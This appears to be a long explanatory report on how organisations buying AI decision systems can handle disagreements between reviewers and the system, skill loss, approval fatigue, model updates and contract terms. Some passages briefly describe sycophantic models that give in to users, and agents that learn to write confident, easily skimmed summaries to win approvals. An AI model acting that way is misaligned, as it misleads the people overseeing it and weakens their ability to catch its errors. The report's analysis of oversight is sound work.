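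Suppose two advisers are each right 80 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their mistakes are independent and they agree, the odds that they are right are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent. If both read the answer off the same document, their agreement adds no information and the figure stays at 80 per cent. When a system scores a claim from the same form that the caseworker reads, the value of their agreement will fall between these extremes.

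A buyer can measure this with its own test results. In the thousand-case example, the caseworker and the system agree on 750 claims and are right on 700 of them, or 93 per cent. The rival product from the first section makes mostly the same mistakes as the caseworker. The two agree on 930 claims and are right on 790, or 85 per cent. The product is just as accurate on its own, so the department learns nothing more about whether an answer is right when the caseworker agrees with it.

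This matters most where an organisation saves work by relying on agreement between the person and the system. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) describes a breast-screening workflow in which a mammogram needs no second human reader if the first reader and the AI both clear it. Scans that two people have cleared are reviewed again if the AI flags them. Cancer detection rose by 10.4 per cent, although the researchers only simulated skipping the second reader. A buyer with the rival product would gain much less from such a rule.

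Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, modelled what happens when people overlook the overlap. A person who treats the system's evidence as entirely new adds it to their own:

combined evidence = own evidence + *β* × system's evidence

Let *β* be how much the person trusts the system, with 1 as full trust, and *λ* the share of the system's clues that the person already has. The person counts those shared clues twice. If the system is weak enough and *λ* is greater than 1 − *β*/2, the person does worse with its help than without it. At full trust this can happen when more than half the clues overlap, but at half trust only when more than three quarters do. Some distrust therefore protects people who double-count, but it also means they gain less from a strong system.

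Kong and colleagues then looked for this double-counting in data from 315 online workers, who answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, saw an answer from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and answered again. Distrust was the larger problem, as the workers gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight that an ideal reasoner would. They took some account of the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own, but the experiment was a weak test of double-counting because only 7 per cent of GPT-4o's evidence and 13 per cent of Llama's overlapped with theirs. Agarwal's radiologists, by contrast, treated the AI's prediction as independent even though they had looked at the same X-ray.

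The researchers also simulated a version of the confidence rule. Whenever a worker and the AI disagreed, a fitted formula selected the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule selected the AI's answer in about 92 per cent of disagreements, whereas the workers had followed the AI in 70 per cent. Accuracy rose from 0.851 to 0.877. GPT-4o alone scored 0.884, so always using its answer would have been simpler and slightly more accurate.

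With Llama, the same kind of rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The workers had read Llama's answers and could sometimes spot poor reasoning that the formula could not detect. The rule also drew on up to 50 earlier attempts by the AI at the same question. Few offices could copy that advantage, since a benefits office, for example, sees each claim only once.

### When nobody sees what the other decision would have led to

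To choose between these rules, an organisation has to know how often overrides are right, but for many decisions it cannot find this out. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them, so it cannot know whether someone detained against the system's advice would have returned. Comparing the judge with the system using only released defendants would be misleading, because the judge chose whom to release.

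Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way round this for bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States. Their method relies on the court assigning cases to judges more or less at random, and on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose three judges release 70, 80 and 90 per cent of the defendants with low risk scores, and 10, 12 and 14 per cent of those released miss court or get arrested again. Extending this trend suggests that the figure would be 16 per cent if a judge released all of them. That is an estimate of the rate if the algorithm made the decisions and released everyone with a low score.

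Suppose these low scorers make up 70 per cent of all defendants. A judge who also releases 70 per cent, but picks a different 70 per cent, can be compared fairly with the algorithm, because with equal release rates the comparison measures skill at judging risk rather than leniency. If 18 per cent of the people this judge releases miss court or reoffend, the judge's overrides have added two percentage points to that rate.

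On this measure, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent would have done better by overriding it at random. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm. Their override rates and experience were similar to those of the other judges, so neither would have identified them. They seem to have made better use of facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

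The result assumes that the line was extended correctly and that judges cared only about misconduct before trial, which was all the law allowed them to consider. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they extended the line in several other ways and when they defined misconduct differently.

*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues, 2024) reports contrasting results from a randomised trial of bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. Chance determined whether the judge saw a risk score. Seeing it did not make the decisions more accurate, and the score alone generally did worse than the judge. A buyer therefore can't assume that its own reviewers resemble either the 90 per cent or the 10 per cent.

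Randomisation also makes the hidden outcomes easier to handle. A hypothetical trial might randomly assign 1,000 defendants to each of two groups. Without scores, the judge releases 600 people who behave well and 100 who do not. With scores, the judge releases 625 who behave well and 95 who do not. Because the assignment is random, each group should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released. The 25 extra releases of people who behaved well therefore represent 25 fewer needless detentions, although nobody knows which detentions were needless. Adding the five fewer harmful releases gives 30 fewer errors.

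A lender could use the same calculation to compare two of the rules. It would follow the reviewer's decision in a random half of disputed applications and the system's in the other half, then count the loans repaid and not repaid in each half. It should cap the size of these loans, since some will go to people it would otherwise have refused.

### When there is no time to argue

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane approached each other at the same height over Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the jet's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issued a command to climb, while the cargo plane's TCAS issued a command to descend. The Russian crew obeyed the controller and the cargo crew obeyed TCAS, so both planes descended. They collided less than a minute after the controller's first instruction,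 killing all 71 people on board.

If both crews had followed TCAS, one plane would have climbed and the other descended. If both had followed the controller, the Russian jet would probably have passed below the cargo plane, because he had told only the Russian jet to descend. Instead, one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller, and the planes collided. German investigators later found that the published instructions on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now clearly require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise.

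TCAS deserved priority over the controller because it had more current information and coordinated its advice between the two planes. Those reasons don't apply to a score on a benefit claim. But other systems also need a rule that everyone affected knows beforehand, because nobody can work out during an emergency who should prevail. A bank with seconds to approve or block a card payment faces a similar problem, and so does a clerk who sees an agent start an odd transfer. When the action can wait, the safest rule is often to hold it first and then settle the dispute.

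### Agents that argue back

With more time, the person and the system could each explain their answer and reconsider. This might achieve what an arbiter does without a third person. If the caseworker held firm on 80 per cent of the 100 claims that only they had got right, and switched on 80 per cent of the 150 that only the system had got right, the score would be 700 + 80 + 120 = 900. If the system gives in whenever it is challenged, the score falls to 800, and if the caseworker always gives in, it falls to 850.

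Language models tend to give in to users, which researchers call sycophancy. *Collaborative Causal Sensemaking* (Jain, 2025) proposes training agents to raise disagreements and work through them with an expert instead. In the paper's example, an agent helps a physics teacher whose pupil keeps misapplying one of Newton's laws. The agent notices that the pupil's diagrams are right but her explanations are wrong, and suggests that the wording confuses her. The agent and teacher test the idea together, and the teacher switches from re-teaching diagrams to clarifying vocabulary. Both then revise their account of what causes the pupil's mistakes (their causal model), and the agent keeps the revised version for later decisions.

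Jain sketches a training objective for this:

objective ≈ success at the task − *a* × (gap between causal models) − *b* × (gap between goals)

The constants *a* and *b* set how much each gap matters. An agent could close the gaps by adopting the expert's mistakes or persuading the expert to adopt its own. Jain recognises both dangers and wants agents to challenge views that the evidence contradicts, but leaves open how to measure shared understanding without rewarding mere agreement. It is also unclear when an agent should interrupt, since each challenge takes up the expert's time. Jain proposes a research agenda and reports no trained agent or trial, so nobody knows whether such exchanges would improve decisions.

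Offices can already use a more modest version. The system shows the fact its score is based on, such as two months without income. The caseworker enters a fact of their own as data, such as the hospital letter, and the system scores the claim again. If the new score still conflicts with the caseworker's judgement, the dispute goes to an arbiter.

### A written procedure for disagreements

The organisation should write down its procedure before the system goes live, beginning with the priority rule, which can differ between kinds of case. In the earlier example, the system does better than the caseworker on typed claims, so its answer could stand unless the caseworker can point to a fact the system did not use. The system does worse on handwritten claims, so the caseworker's answer should stand for those. An exception for missing facts fits what is known about the hotline staff in Allegheny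 County and the most successful bail judges.

A time limit only works if the procedure also specifies what happens when it runs out. The default should be whichever action is easier to undo. For a benefit that someone already receives, the office might allow five working days and continue payment until then. For an agent's transfer, the organisation might hold the money for an hour and then cancel the transfer.

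The reviewer should record their first answer, their final answer and a short reason for any disagreement with the system. A choice of three reasons may be enough: the system lacked a fact, had a fact wrong, or drew the wrong conclusion from the right facts. The office should also ask for a reason when the reviewer gives way to the system. Otherwise it will have no record of the cases in which a reviewer gave up a right answer because the system disagreed.

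Disputes need two escalation routes. One leads to an arbiter who can settle the individual claim, preferably someone who reads the file before learning which answer came from the system. The ScreenTrustCAD panels knew which flags came from the AI, and they gave those flags less weight than a radiologist's. The other route leads to someone who can correct or suspend the system when several reviewers report the same fault. Claimants should still be able to appeal, because they may know something that is not in the file.

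People who override the system also need protection, because they can blame the system if they follow a wrong score, but a wrong override is their own. Someone who expects twice as much trouble for a wrong override as for a wrong acceptance will override only when they are more than two-thirds sure the system is wrong. Some evidence suggests that officials think this way. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that recommendations of leniency raised lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases, apparently because judges who followed them had less to fear from a mistake. The procedure should therefore say that nobody will face discipline for an override made within their authority and for a recorded reason, even if it turns out badly. Managers should not set targets for override rates either, since the best and worst judges in Angelova's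 study overrode at similar rates.

The office should review outcomes every few months, counting right and wrong overrides for each kind of case. It should be cautious about judging individuals on these counts. A caseworker who is right on 60 of 105 overrides has a success rate of 57 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 67 per cent, so even a year's record may not distinguish skill from luck. The review should also include a random sample of cases on which everyone agreed, because looking only at disputes would miss the 50 shared errors. According to AuntMinnieEurope, Dembrower has suggested that radiologists meet periodically to revisit the cases the AI flagged, to get a feeling for how it decides.

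Reviews should also cover disagreements that did not end in disaster. Seventeen months before Überlingen, two Japan Airlines planes nearly collided after a controller told one crew to descend and TCAS told them to climb. The crew followed the controller, as one crew later did at Überlingen, and about 100 people were hurt in the manoeuvre that avoided the crash. The rules had not changed by the time the same conflict arose there.

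## Whether people and systems do better or worse together over time

An acceptance test shows how well reviewers and a system work together in the week of the test. Over the following years, reviewers may learn where the system goes wrong, but they may also lose some of their ability to do the work without it, and the vendor may replace the version they know. If a department's reviewers agree with the system more often each month, they may have learnt to follow it when it is right, they may have stopped noticing its mistakes, or an update may have made it more accurate. The agreement rate doesn't show which of these happened, so the buyer has to measure each kind of change separately.

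### Learning what a confidence figure means

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn to correct for a system whose stated confidence is misleading. In their online experiment, 200 people watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, and judged whether the answer was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the animation didn't help. Participants could learn only from the AI's stated confidence and the feedback immediately after each of 50 trials. The AI was right half the time for everyone, but its confidence meant something different in each of four groups.

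| The AI's stated confidence | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: usually above 50% when right and below 50% when wrong | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed: higher when the AI was wrong | 42% | 69% |

All four groups improved. People whose AI was overconfident accepted 62 per cent of its wrong answers at the start and only 19 per cent by the end. Li and Steyvers explain this with a simple model:

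log odds that the AI seems right = *b* + *w* × log odds of its stated confidence

Here *b* is a person's general trust in the AI, and *w* is how strongly they respond to its stated confidence. After each trial, both change in proportion to the surprise, the gap between how likely the person thought the AI was to be right and whether it was. When the AI states a confidence of 50 per cent, the log odds are zero, so the person's estimate depends only on *b*. In the group with the overconfident AI, *b* fell from 0.62 to −1.9. These people at first treated an answer given with 50 per cent confidence as 65 per cent likely to be right, and by the end as only 13 per cent likely.

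Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In that group, 44 per cent of people were still right at most 60 per cent of the time over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15 per cent in the other groups. Like everyone else, they had started by assuming that higher confidence meant a better answer, and they hardly changed how they responded to it. A confidence figure that is always too high may therefore do less lasting harm than one that is reversed for some kinds of case.

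The experiment made learning unusually easy. Someone who used the confidence figure perfectly would have been right 97 per cent of the time, and few commercial systems provide such an informative figure. The figure's meaning also stayed the same throughout the session, so the results don't show how quickly people unlearn a habit after a system update.

### Four rounds of a quiz

People also seem to learn about particular systems when they can draw on their own knowledge. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced trivia players worked in teams with 16 AI agents. Before each round, every team chose two agents, knowing only their nicknames and what it had seen them do. For the questions they answered jointly, the players first agreed on an answer, then saw each agent's answer, confidence and explanation before giving a final answer.

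The players' first answers were right 42.8 per cent of the time and their final answers 81.7 per cent. Always picking the better of the two agents' answers would have scored 77.6 per cent, so the players contributed something of their own. When they had no answer or were unsure, which was about half the time, they adopted an agent's answer in 96.3 per cent of cases, and the AI was right in 73.4 per cent of these. Adopting an agent's answer was reasonable when they had no better one, but it doesn't show that they could tell good answers from bad.

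The teams' choices between agents are better evidence of learning. When the two agents disagreed, teams picked the right answer 27.1 per cent of the time at first and 75.0 per cent later. This rise may overstate how much they learnt. The tournaments had only four rounds, and the questions had a different theme in each game. The matches also ended in knockout play, so the later figures may come from stronger teams.

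The players seem to have learnt which agents to trust rather than how to read a confidence figure. When they gave an agent's confidence as the reason for a decision, they were right only 52.3 per cent of the time. They also remained vulnerable to misleading agreement. When one agent repeated the team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other agent's correct answer 64.5 per cent of the time.

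### Why an office may teach its reviewers less

People in both studies soon found out whether an answer was right, but a caseworker may wait months or never find out. Suppose a caseworker handles 35 claims a day, the system is wrong on 15 per cent of them, and one error in ten eventually comes to light through an appeal or an audit. Participants in the dots experiment saw about 25 wrong answers in nine minutes. The caseworker would have to handle nearly ten weeks of claims for 25 of the system's errors to eventually come to light, and would hear about each one long after forgetting the file.

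The errors people discover are also unrepresentative. Hardly anyone appeals against an overpayment, so a caseworker could conclude that the system is too harsh when it is too generous just as often. Reviewers who don't learn how cases turned out may judge the system by how often it agrees with them, and so trust it even where they make the same mistakes. Years of experience with a system could then make reviewers more confident without making them better at spotting its errors.

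### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Reviewers may get worse at working without the system. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths, and then used it on some days and not on others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

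The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This doesn't prove that the AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have been busier. Even with the AI, doctors in the later period found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest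 that trials may overstate the benefit of AI because doctors who use it on some patients do worse on the others. But fewer adenomas among the later patients would also explain the 25.3 per cent figure. Doctors found almost the same average number of advanced adenomas, which carry a higher risk of cancer, in both periods.

Two studies published since then found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Less experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 31.9 per cent of patients before they had the AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent after they stopped using it. For experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent. After the researchers adjusted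 for differences between patients, neither group's results after the AI differed significantly from those before it.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The doctors in their study had stopped using AI by the last phase, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. However, the Norwegian result doesn't rule out a lasting loss, because the margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, almost as large as the one in Poland.

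The other study, by Okumura and colleagues (2025), *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a Japanese centre that had installed AI in half its examination rooms. Over three years, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving without AI, and the others showed no significant change. Gains from three years of ordinary practice could have hidden some loss of skill, and the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) notes that the study was not randomised. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Deskilling is therefore a serious possibility that a buyer should monitor, but it is not yet an established effect of medical AI.

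### What lost skill would cost

Even a modest loss of skill could cancel the benefit of human review. Suppose that, after two years of using the system, the caseworker in the thousand-case example makes the same mistake as the system on 40 of the 100 cases that only the caseworker used to get right.

| | At purchase | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 700 | 700 |
| Only the person right | 100 | 60 |
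| Only the system right | 150 | 150 |
| Neither right | 50 | 90 |
| Best possible score | 950 | 910 |
| Score with *s* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.7 | 865 | 841 |

The caseworker handles disagreements as well as before, but the pair now scores below the system's own 850. The caseworker and the system also agree on 790 cases instead of 750, which a manager could mistake for progress.

The effect is smaller if the caseworker instead starts getting wrong 40 of the 700 cases that both used to get right. The system still gets those cases right, so the best possible score remains 950, and the pair scores 853. In either example, the caseworker alone would now get 760 cases right instead of 800, which the department would discover if it had to turn the system off.

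### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

A clerk who oversees an agent may do even less of the original work than a caseworker who reads each file. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this kind of oversight damages the abilities it depends on. People who are repeatedly prompted to approve an agent's actions, and nearly always do, stop paying attention to what they are approving, which is known as approval fatigue. The agent's plans and actions also accumulate faster than anyone can read them. As people do less of the work themselves, they lose practice and lose track of what the agent is doing, so they are least prepared when something unusual happens. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial automation in 1983.

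Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. If a vendor counts users' approvals as successes when training the agent, careless approvals may teach it to write confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim.

Their paper argues a position and reports no new experiment. Its evidence for approval fatigue comes partly from developers' accounts of supervising coding agents and an engineering post from the AI company Anthropic. Its evidence for the loss of critical thinking comes from research into other forms of automation and early evidence that people's brain connectivity was lower when they wrote essays with a language model. That finding doesn't show that they would become worse at catching an agent's errors. A high approval rate isn't proof of fatigue either. If 98 of an agent's 100 requests are acceptable, an attentive clerk will approve only two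 fewer than an inattentive clerk who approves them all.

The argument also combines fatigue with loss of skill, which needs a different remedy. A break may help a tired clerk recover, but it will not teach a clerk who has forgotten how to match invoices with delivery notes. The evidence for fatigue seems to support limiting approval requests more strongly than it supports a claim of permanent harm.

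Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise during a long plan. This difference is real, but the quiz players adapted quickly when they could see who had been right. Adaptation therefore seems to depend at least partly on feedback, which an organisation can supply.

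Mitchell and colleagues think better explanations and activity logs would help, but point out that a tired person may not read them and that no screen design removes the fatigue of a long session. This is a good reason to change working hours as well as software.

A more ambitious objection is that developers will eventually align agents so well with what people want that nobody needs to oversee them. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this, and that developers who train agents on human ratings may be relying on the same tired people. Their reply supports keeping some oversight for now, but it doesn't show that a person should approve every step. A person can also set limits and audit the results, as argued in the section on delegation.

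Under their proposed protocols, an organisation would specify what an agent may do without permission and let it finish a logical unit of work before asking for a review. The organisation would require breaks, rotate staff between tasks, split long shifts and have staff regularly do the underlying work without AI. It would also plant known errors and give reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. It would not reward reviewers for volume or let anyone give an approval they benefit from.

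Some of these measures could conflict. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest asking reviewers questions such as what evidence would change their mind, but the accounts clerk could find it tiring to answer one for every small invoice. It would be better to reserve the questions for unusual or large payments. Mitchell and colleagues also recognise that managers could use data on review times and approval rates to judge staff, who could respond by waiting a few extra seconds before clicking.

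### Updates that break good habits

A vendor can make a system more accurate and still make its users' decisions worse. Suppose caseworkers have learnt to follow the system on typed claims and their own judgement on handwritten ones, which gives the 920 right answers in the earlier example. An update then raises the number of claims the system gets right on its own from 850 to 880. It gets 70 more handwritten claims right, but only 55 of the 100 typed claims from self-employed people, down from 95. Caseworkers who keep their old habits now get 720 typed claims and 160 handwritten ones right, a total of 880, which is 40 fewer than before the update. They could recover 25 of those if they learnt to use their own judgement on typed claims from self-employed people.

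Bansal, Nushi and colleagues demonstrated this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). They found that an update could improve an AI's accuracy and still hurt the performance of people working with it, because it failed in cases where they had learnt to trust it. They defined a measure of how well an update preserves what users can rely on:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

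In the example, if the 40 self-employed claims are the only new errors, compatibility is 810 ÷ 850, or 95 per cent. That score is high, but all 40 errors are in claims that caseworkers have stopped checking, so the buyer needs the list of new errors as well as the score. Bansal and colleagues also showed that developers can reduce new errors by penalising them during training, though this sometimes lowers overall accuracy.

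Language models can also improve at one task while getting worse at another. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 per cent in March to 51 per cent in June, but it got better at questions that required several reasoning steps. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too eager to agree with users. OpenAI later said the update had done well in its standard tests, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

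Such an update might mislead a reviewer who tests answers by challenging them, because the model would back down more often, even when it was right. But neither example includes a measure of the effect on people's decisions, and both models are now old. The examples show that behaviour can change unevenly between versions, but not how often current updates harm users.

### What to require in operation

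A buyer can turn these risks into operating requirements, but researchers have tested some of the measures much more than others.

| Requirement | What evidence exists | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | People learnt from immediate feedback in experiments | Whether late or partial feedback works in an office |
| Periodic unaided cases | Researchers have used them to measure doctors' skill | Whether they prevent skill loss |
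| Rotation and breaks | Mitchell and colleagues propose them, drawing on work about fatigue | Whether they help people oversee agents |
| Seeded errors | Experience of failures made people check a simple aid more carefully | Whether planted errors keep reviewers alert for years |
| Retesting after updates | An experiment showed that a better AI can worsen joint performance | How much retesting is enough |
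| Triggers for suspension | The quiz teams gained by silencing weak agents | Which limits suit a given office |

The office should send outcomes back to the reviewer who decided the case. If outcomes never become known, a panel can decide a random sample of those cases within a week or two, while the reviewer still remembers the files. Reviewers should also hear about cases the system got right, so that they don't learn only from its failures. A monthly summary for each kind of claim would help them see patterns that a few cases would not reveal.

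Cases that staff decide without the system show whether they are losing skill. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80 to 75 per cent, an office needs about 1,090 of these unaided cases in each period it compares. For an office with 30 caseworkers, that is roughly one day's work each per period. An accuracy estimate from one caseworker's 35 or so cases has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the results are more useful for judging the office than the individual.

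Unaided work may not be enough to preserve skill. In the Polish study, doctors worked without AI in 47 per cent of the later colonoscopies, yet found fewer adenomas in them than before. If the AI did cause that fall, an occasional unaided day would probably not have prevented it. Some professions have begun to plan for continued training. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, a consensus statement from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE), covers both acquiring and maintaining the competence to use AI.

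Staff should rotate between tasks slowly enough to learn the system. An accounts clerk who moves to another task every few days may stay alert but never discover which invoices the agent handles badly. The office could vary each clerk's tasks within the day to limit fatigue, while keeping the clerk responsible for the same few kinds of invoice for several months.

Organisations can measure whether reviewers still catch mistakes by planting known errors among real cases. If 30 caseworkers each handle 35 claims a day, the office decides about 21,000 claims in a month of 20 working days. Planting 100 errors would add less than half a per cent to the workload and measure the catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. The errors should come from the version of the system in use. One miss should not trigger retraining, although Mitchell and colleagues' proposal might suggest that it should.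 A reviewer who normally catches 60 per cent of errors will miss three in a row about 6 per cent of the time.

Before staff use an updated system, the buyer should run the old and new versions on a confidential set of cases with known answers, which requires advance notice from the vendor. A language model can give different answers to the same case, so the buyer should run each version several times before counting a change as a new error. If the new errors cluster in one kind of case, reviewers should see examples and take a short test on them. The buyer should also replace some of the saved cases regularly so that the set continues to resemble current work.

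People tend to act late when they rely on their own impressions, which is another reason to set triggers for suspension in advance. In the quiz tournaments, teams could mute an agent that kept giving wrong answers on its own. Muting helped eight of the nine teams, but 73 per cent of the decisions to mute came later than was best in hindsight.

A trigger also needs to allow for chance variation. Suppose the system's normal error rate is 5 per cent and the office audits 400 decisions a month. A trigger at 7 per cent would cause a false alarm about once every two years. If the true rate rose to 8 per cent, the audit would detect the increase in about four months out of five. The office could respond to the first alarm by auditing more cases, and suspend the system if the larger sample confirmed the problem. It should suspend the system immediately for an error that could cause serious harm.

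Suspending the system helps only if the staff can do better than the faulty system. The office should therefore compare the system's accuracy with its staff's current accuracy when they work unaided, not their accuracy when it bought the system. If the staff's accuracy has fallen from 80 to 76 per cent and the system's has fallen to 78 per cent, giving the staff every claim would add errors. The office would do better to return to the previous version of the system while it retrains its staff.

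## What a contract can require, and the case for asking less

Every test, log and notice a buyer demands costs money, and a vendor can raise its price to cover it or decide not to bid. A buyer that asks for too much could therefore end up with a worse system. Industry groups made this argument when GSA consulted on its contract clause for language models. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, asked for a phased start and lighter compliance burdens. BSA, which represents software companies, said firms supplying a language model as a service probably couldn't comply, and that the clause should cover them only if they build and run custom systems for the government. GSA then softened the text, but the Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, still thought parts of it could keep technology companies out of the public sector, according to FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*.

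These groups would profit from lighter terms, but the government shares some of their concern. In its purchasing memorandum, M-25-22, OMB lists a competitive market first among its three aims, because competition should bring better products at lower cost. It wants agencies to write clear and specific requirements, seek out companies that have never sold to the government, and avoid requirements that limit vendors needlessly.

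A small calculation shows what a lost bidder might cost. Suppose the products on the market are right on between 75 and 90 per cent of a buyer's claims, spread evenly over that range. With *n* bidders, the best product will on average be right on

75 + 15 × *n* ÷ (*n* + 1) per cent.

On average, the best product is right in 87.5 per cent of cases with five bidders and 85 per cent with two. If heavy requirements drive away three of the five, the buyer loses 25 right answers in every 1,000, almost as many as the 30 that separated the two reviewers in the thousand-case example. But the buyer gets the best product only if it can tell which one that is. A buyer who chooses among five bids at random gets 82.5 per cent on average, which is worse than the 85 per cent from two bids and a good test. The argument therefore favours dropping requirements that don't help the buyer compare products or use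 them well, but it is weaker as a case against testing.

Vendors also object that they cannot guarantee how the buyer's staff will perform. A vendor doesn't hire the caseworkers or decide that they get four minutes per claim. If it had to pay whenever the caseworkers and the system together fell below a target, it would charge for the risk that the buyer manages them badly. The buyer would also have less reason to train its staff well, since the vendor would pay for the failures.

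### Dividing the duties

This objection holds for guarantees, but a buyer can avoid the problem by making each party responsible for what it controls. The vendor supplies the logs, the confidence figures, access for testing and notice of changes. The buyer tests the system with its own staff, trains them and gives them enough time.

GSA moved in this direction when it revised its clause. Its June 2026 draft gave duties to four kinds of company, based on their role in supplying the model. Nvidia objected that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". Under the final clause, a subcontractor has duties only if it handles government data, as FedScoop reported.

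Responsibility for the joint result is harder to divide, because the result depends on both parties. The buyer can make this easier by measuring its staff's unaided accuracy before the tender and telling bidders the figure. The vendor then has to fix the system if it misses its own target in the acceptance test, and the buyer pays for another test if its staff do worse unaided than the stated figure. If the system and the staff both meet their targets but still do badly together, the cause is probably the screen, the training or the oversight policy. The vendor can change the screen at a price agreed in advance, while the buyer changes the training or the policy.

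### What existing terms cover

Several governments and professional bodies have published contract terms or guidance that buyers can start from. Six of these show how much work they leave to the buyer.

M-25-22 applies to federal contracts that agencies put out to tender from 30 September 2025, and to older contracts that they extend after that date. It does not cover common commercial products that include some AI, such as a word processor that suggests text. Its strongest terms concern testing. Vendors must give agencies the access and time to evaluate the system independently. An agency can let the vendor run the tests instead, but it must monitor them closely and obtain results that are, if practicable, detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce. The contract must not stop the agency from sharing the results internally.

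OMB also wants demonstrations in scenarios that closely resemble real use. An agency could include its own caseworkers in such a demonstration, but the memorandum doesn't require this. Nor does it set a procedure for a reviewer who disagrees with the system, although it suggests collecting feedback from users.

GSA issued its clause on 28 September 2026. It applies only if a language model is a "material feature" of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). An agency that buys a conventional scoring model gets none of the clause's protections unless it writes them into the contract.

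On trust, the clause requires vendors to make reasonable efforts to build models that prioritise accuracy, and the models must acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. This could help reviewers, but a model that added the same caution to every answer would arguably comply without showing anyone which answers were wrong. The government may also run automated assessments of the model, but these test the software without the people who use it.

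The clause is more detailed about changes to the model. Legal 500 lists a 30-day notice period before a vendor adds or replaces a model. When another company supplies the model and withdraws it, the vendor has five business days to report this and must use its best efforts to provide the successor. FedScoop reports a separate seven-day deadline for telling the government about changes that materially worsen the model's performance, truthfulness, bias or safeguards. If the vendor took all seven days, 30 caseworkers who each decide 35 claims a day would decide 5,250 claims in the five working days before the notice arrived.

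GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), had terms, since dropped, that would have helped more with retesting than the final clause. It required reasonable efforts to let agencies use the old and new models side by side for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The joint test described earlier takes 24 reviewers about 12 hours each, so an agency could have repeated it within either period. The draft also required links to the sources behind each answer, with relevant excerpts. The final clause requires a summary of recorded steps, which is less useful to a reviewer who wants to check a fact.

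The government can suspend use of the model at any time. Under the June draft, it could do so only until the vendor had dealt with the performance problem. This right is valuable to the agency, but it doesn't let an individual caseworker override an answer. The financial remedy is modest. If the government ends an order because the vendor broke the terms, the vendor's liability for the cost of shutting the system down is capped at 25 per cent of the order, or $100,000 on a $400,000 order.

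The March draft included logs and metadata in the data that the government owns, but the final clause excludes metadata and system logs from the model's "Data Outputs", as Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains. A record of which recommendations a caseworker overrode might count as a system log or as something the agency entered. If it counts as a log, the agency may have no right to take it to the next vendor, and would lose its evidence of where people and the system went wrong. One sentence in the contract assigning these records to the agency would prevent this.

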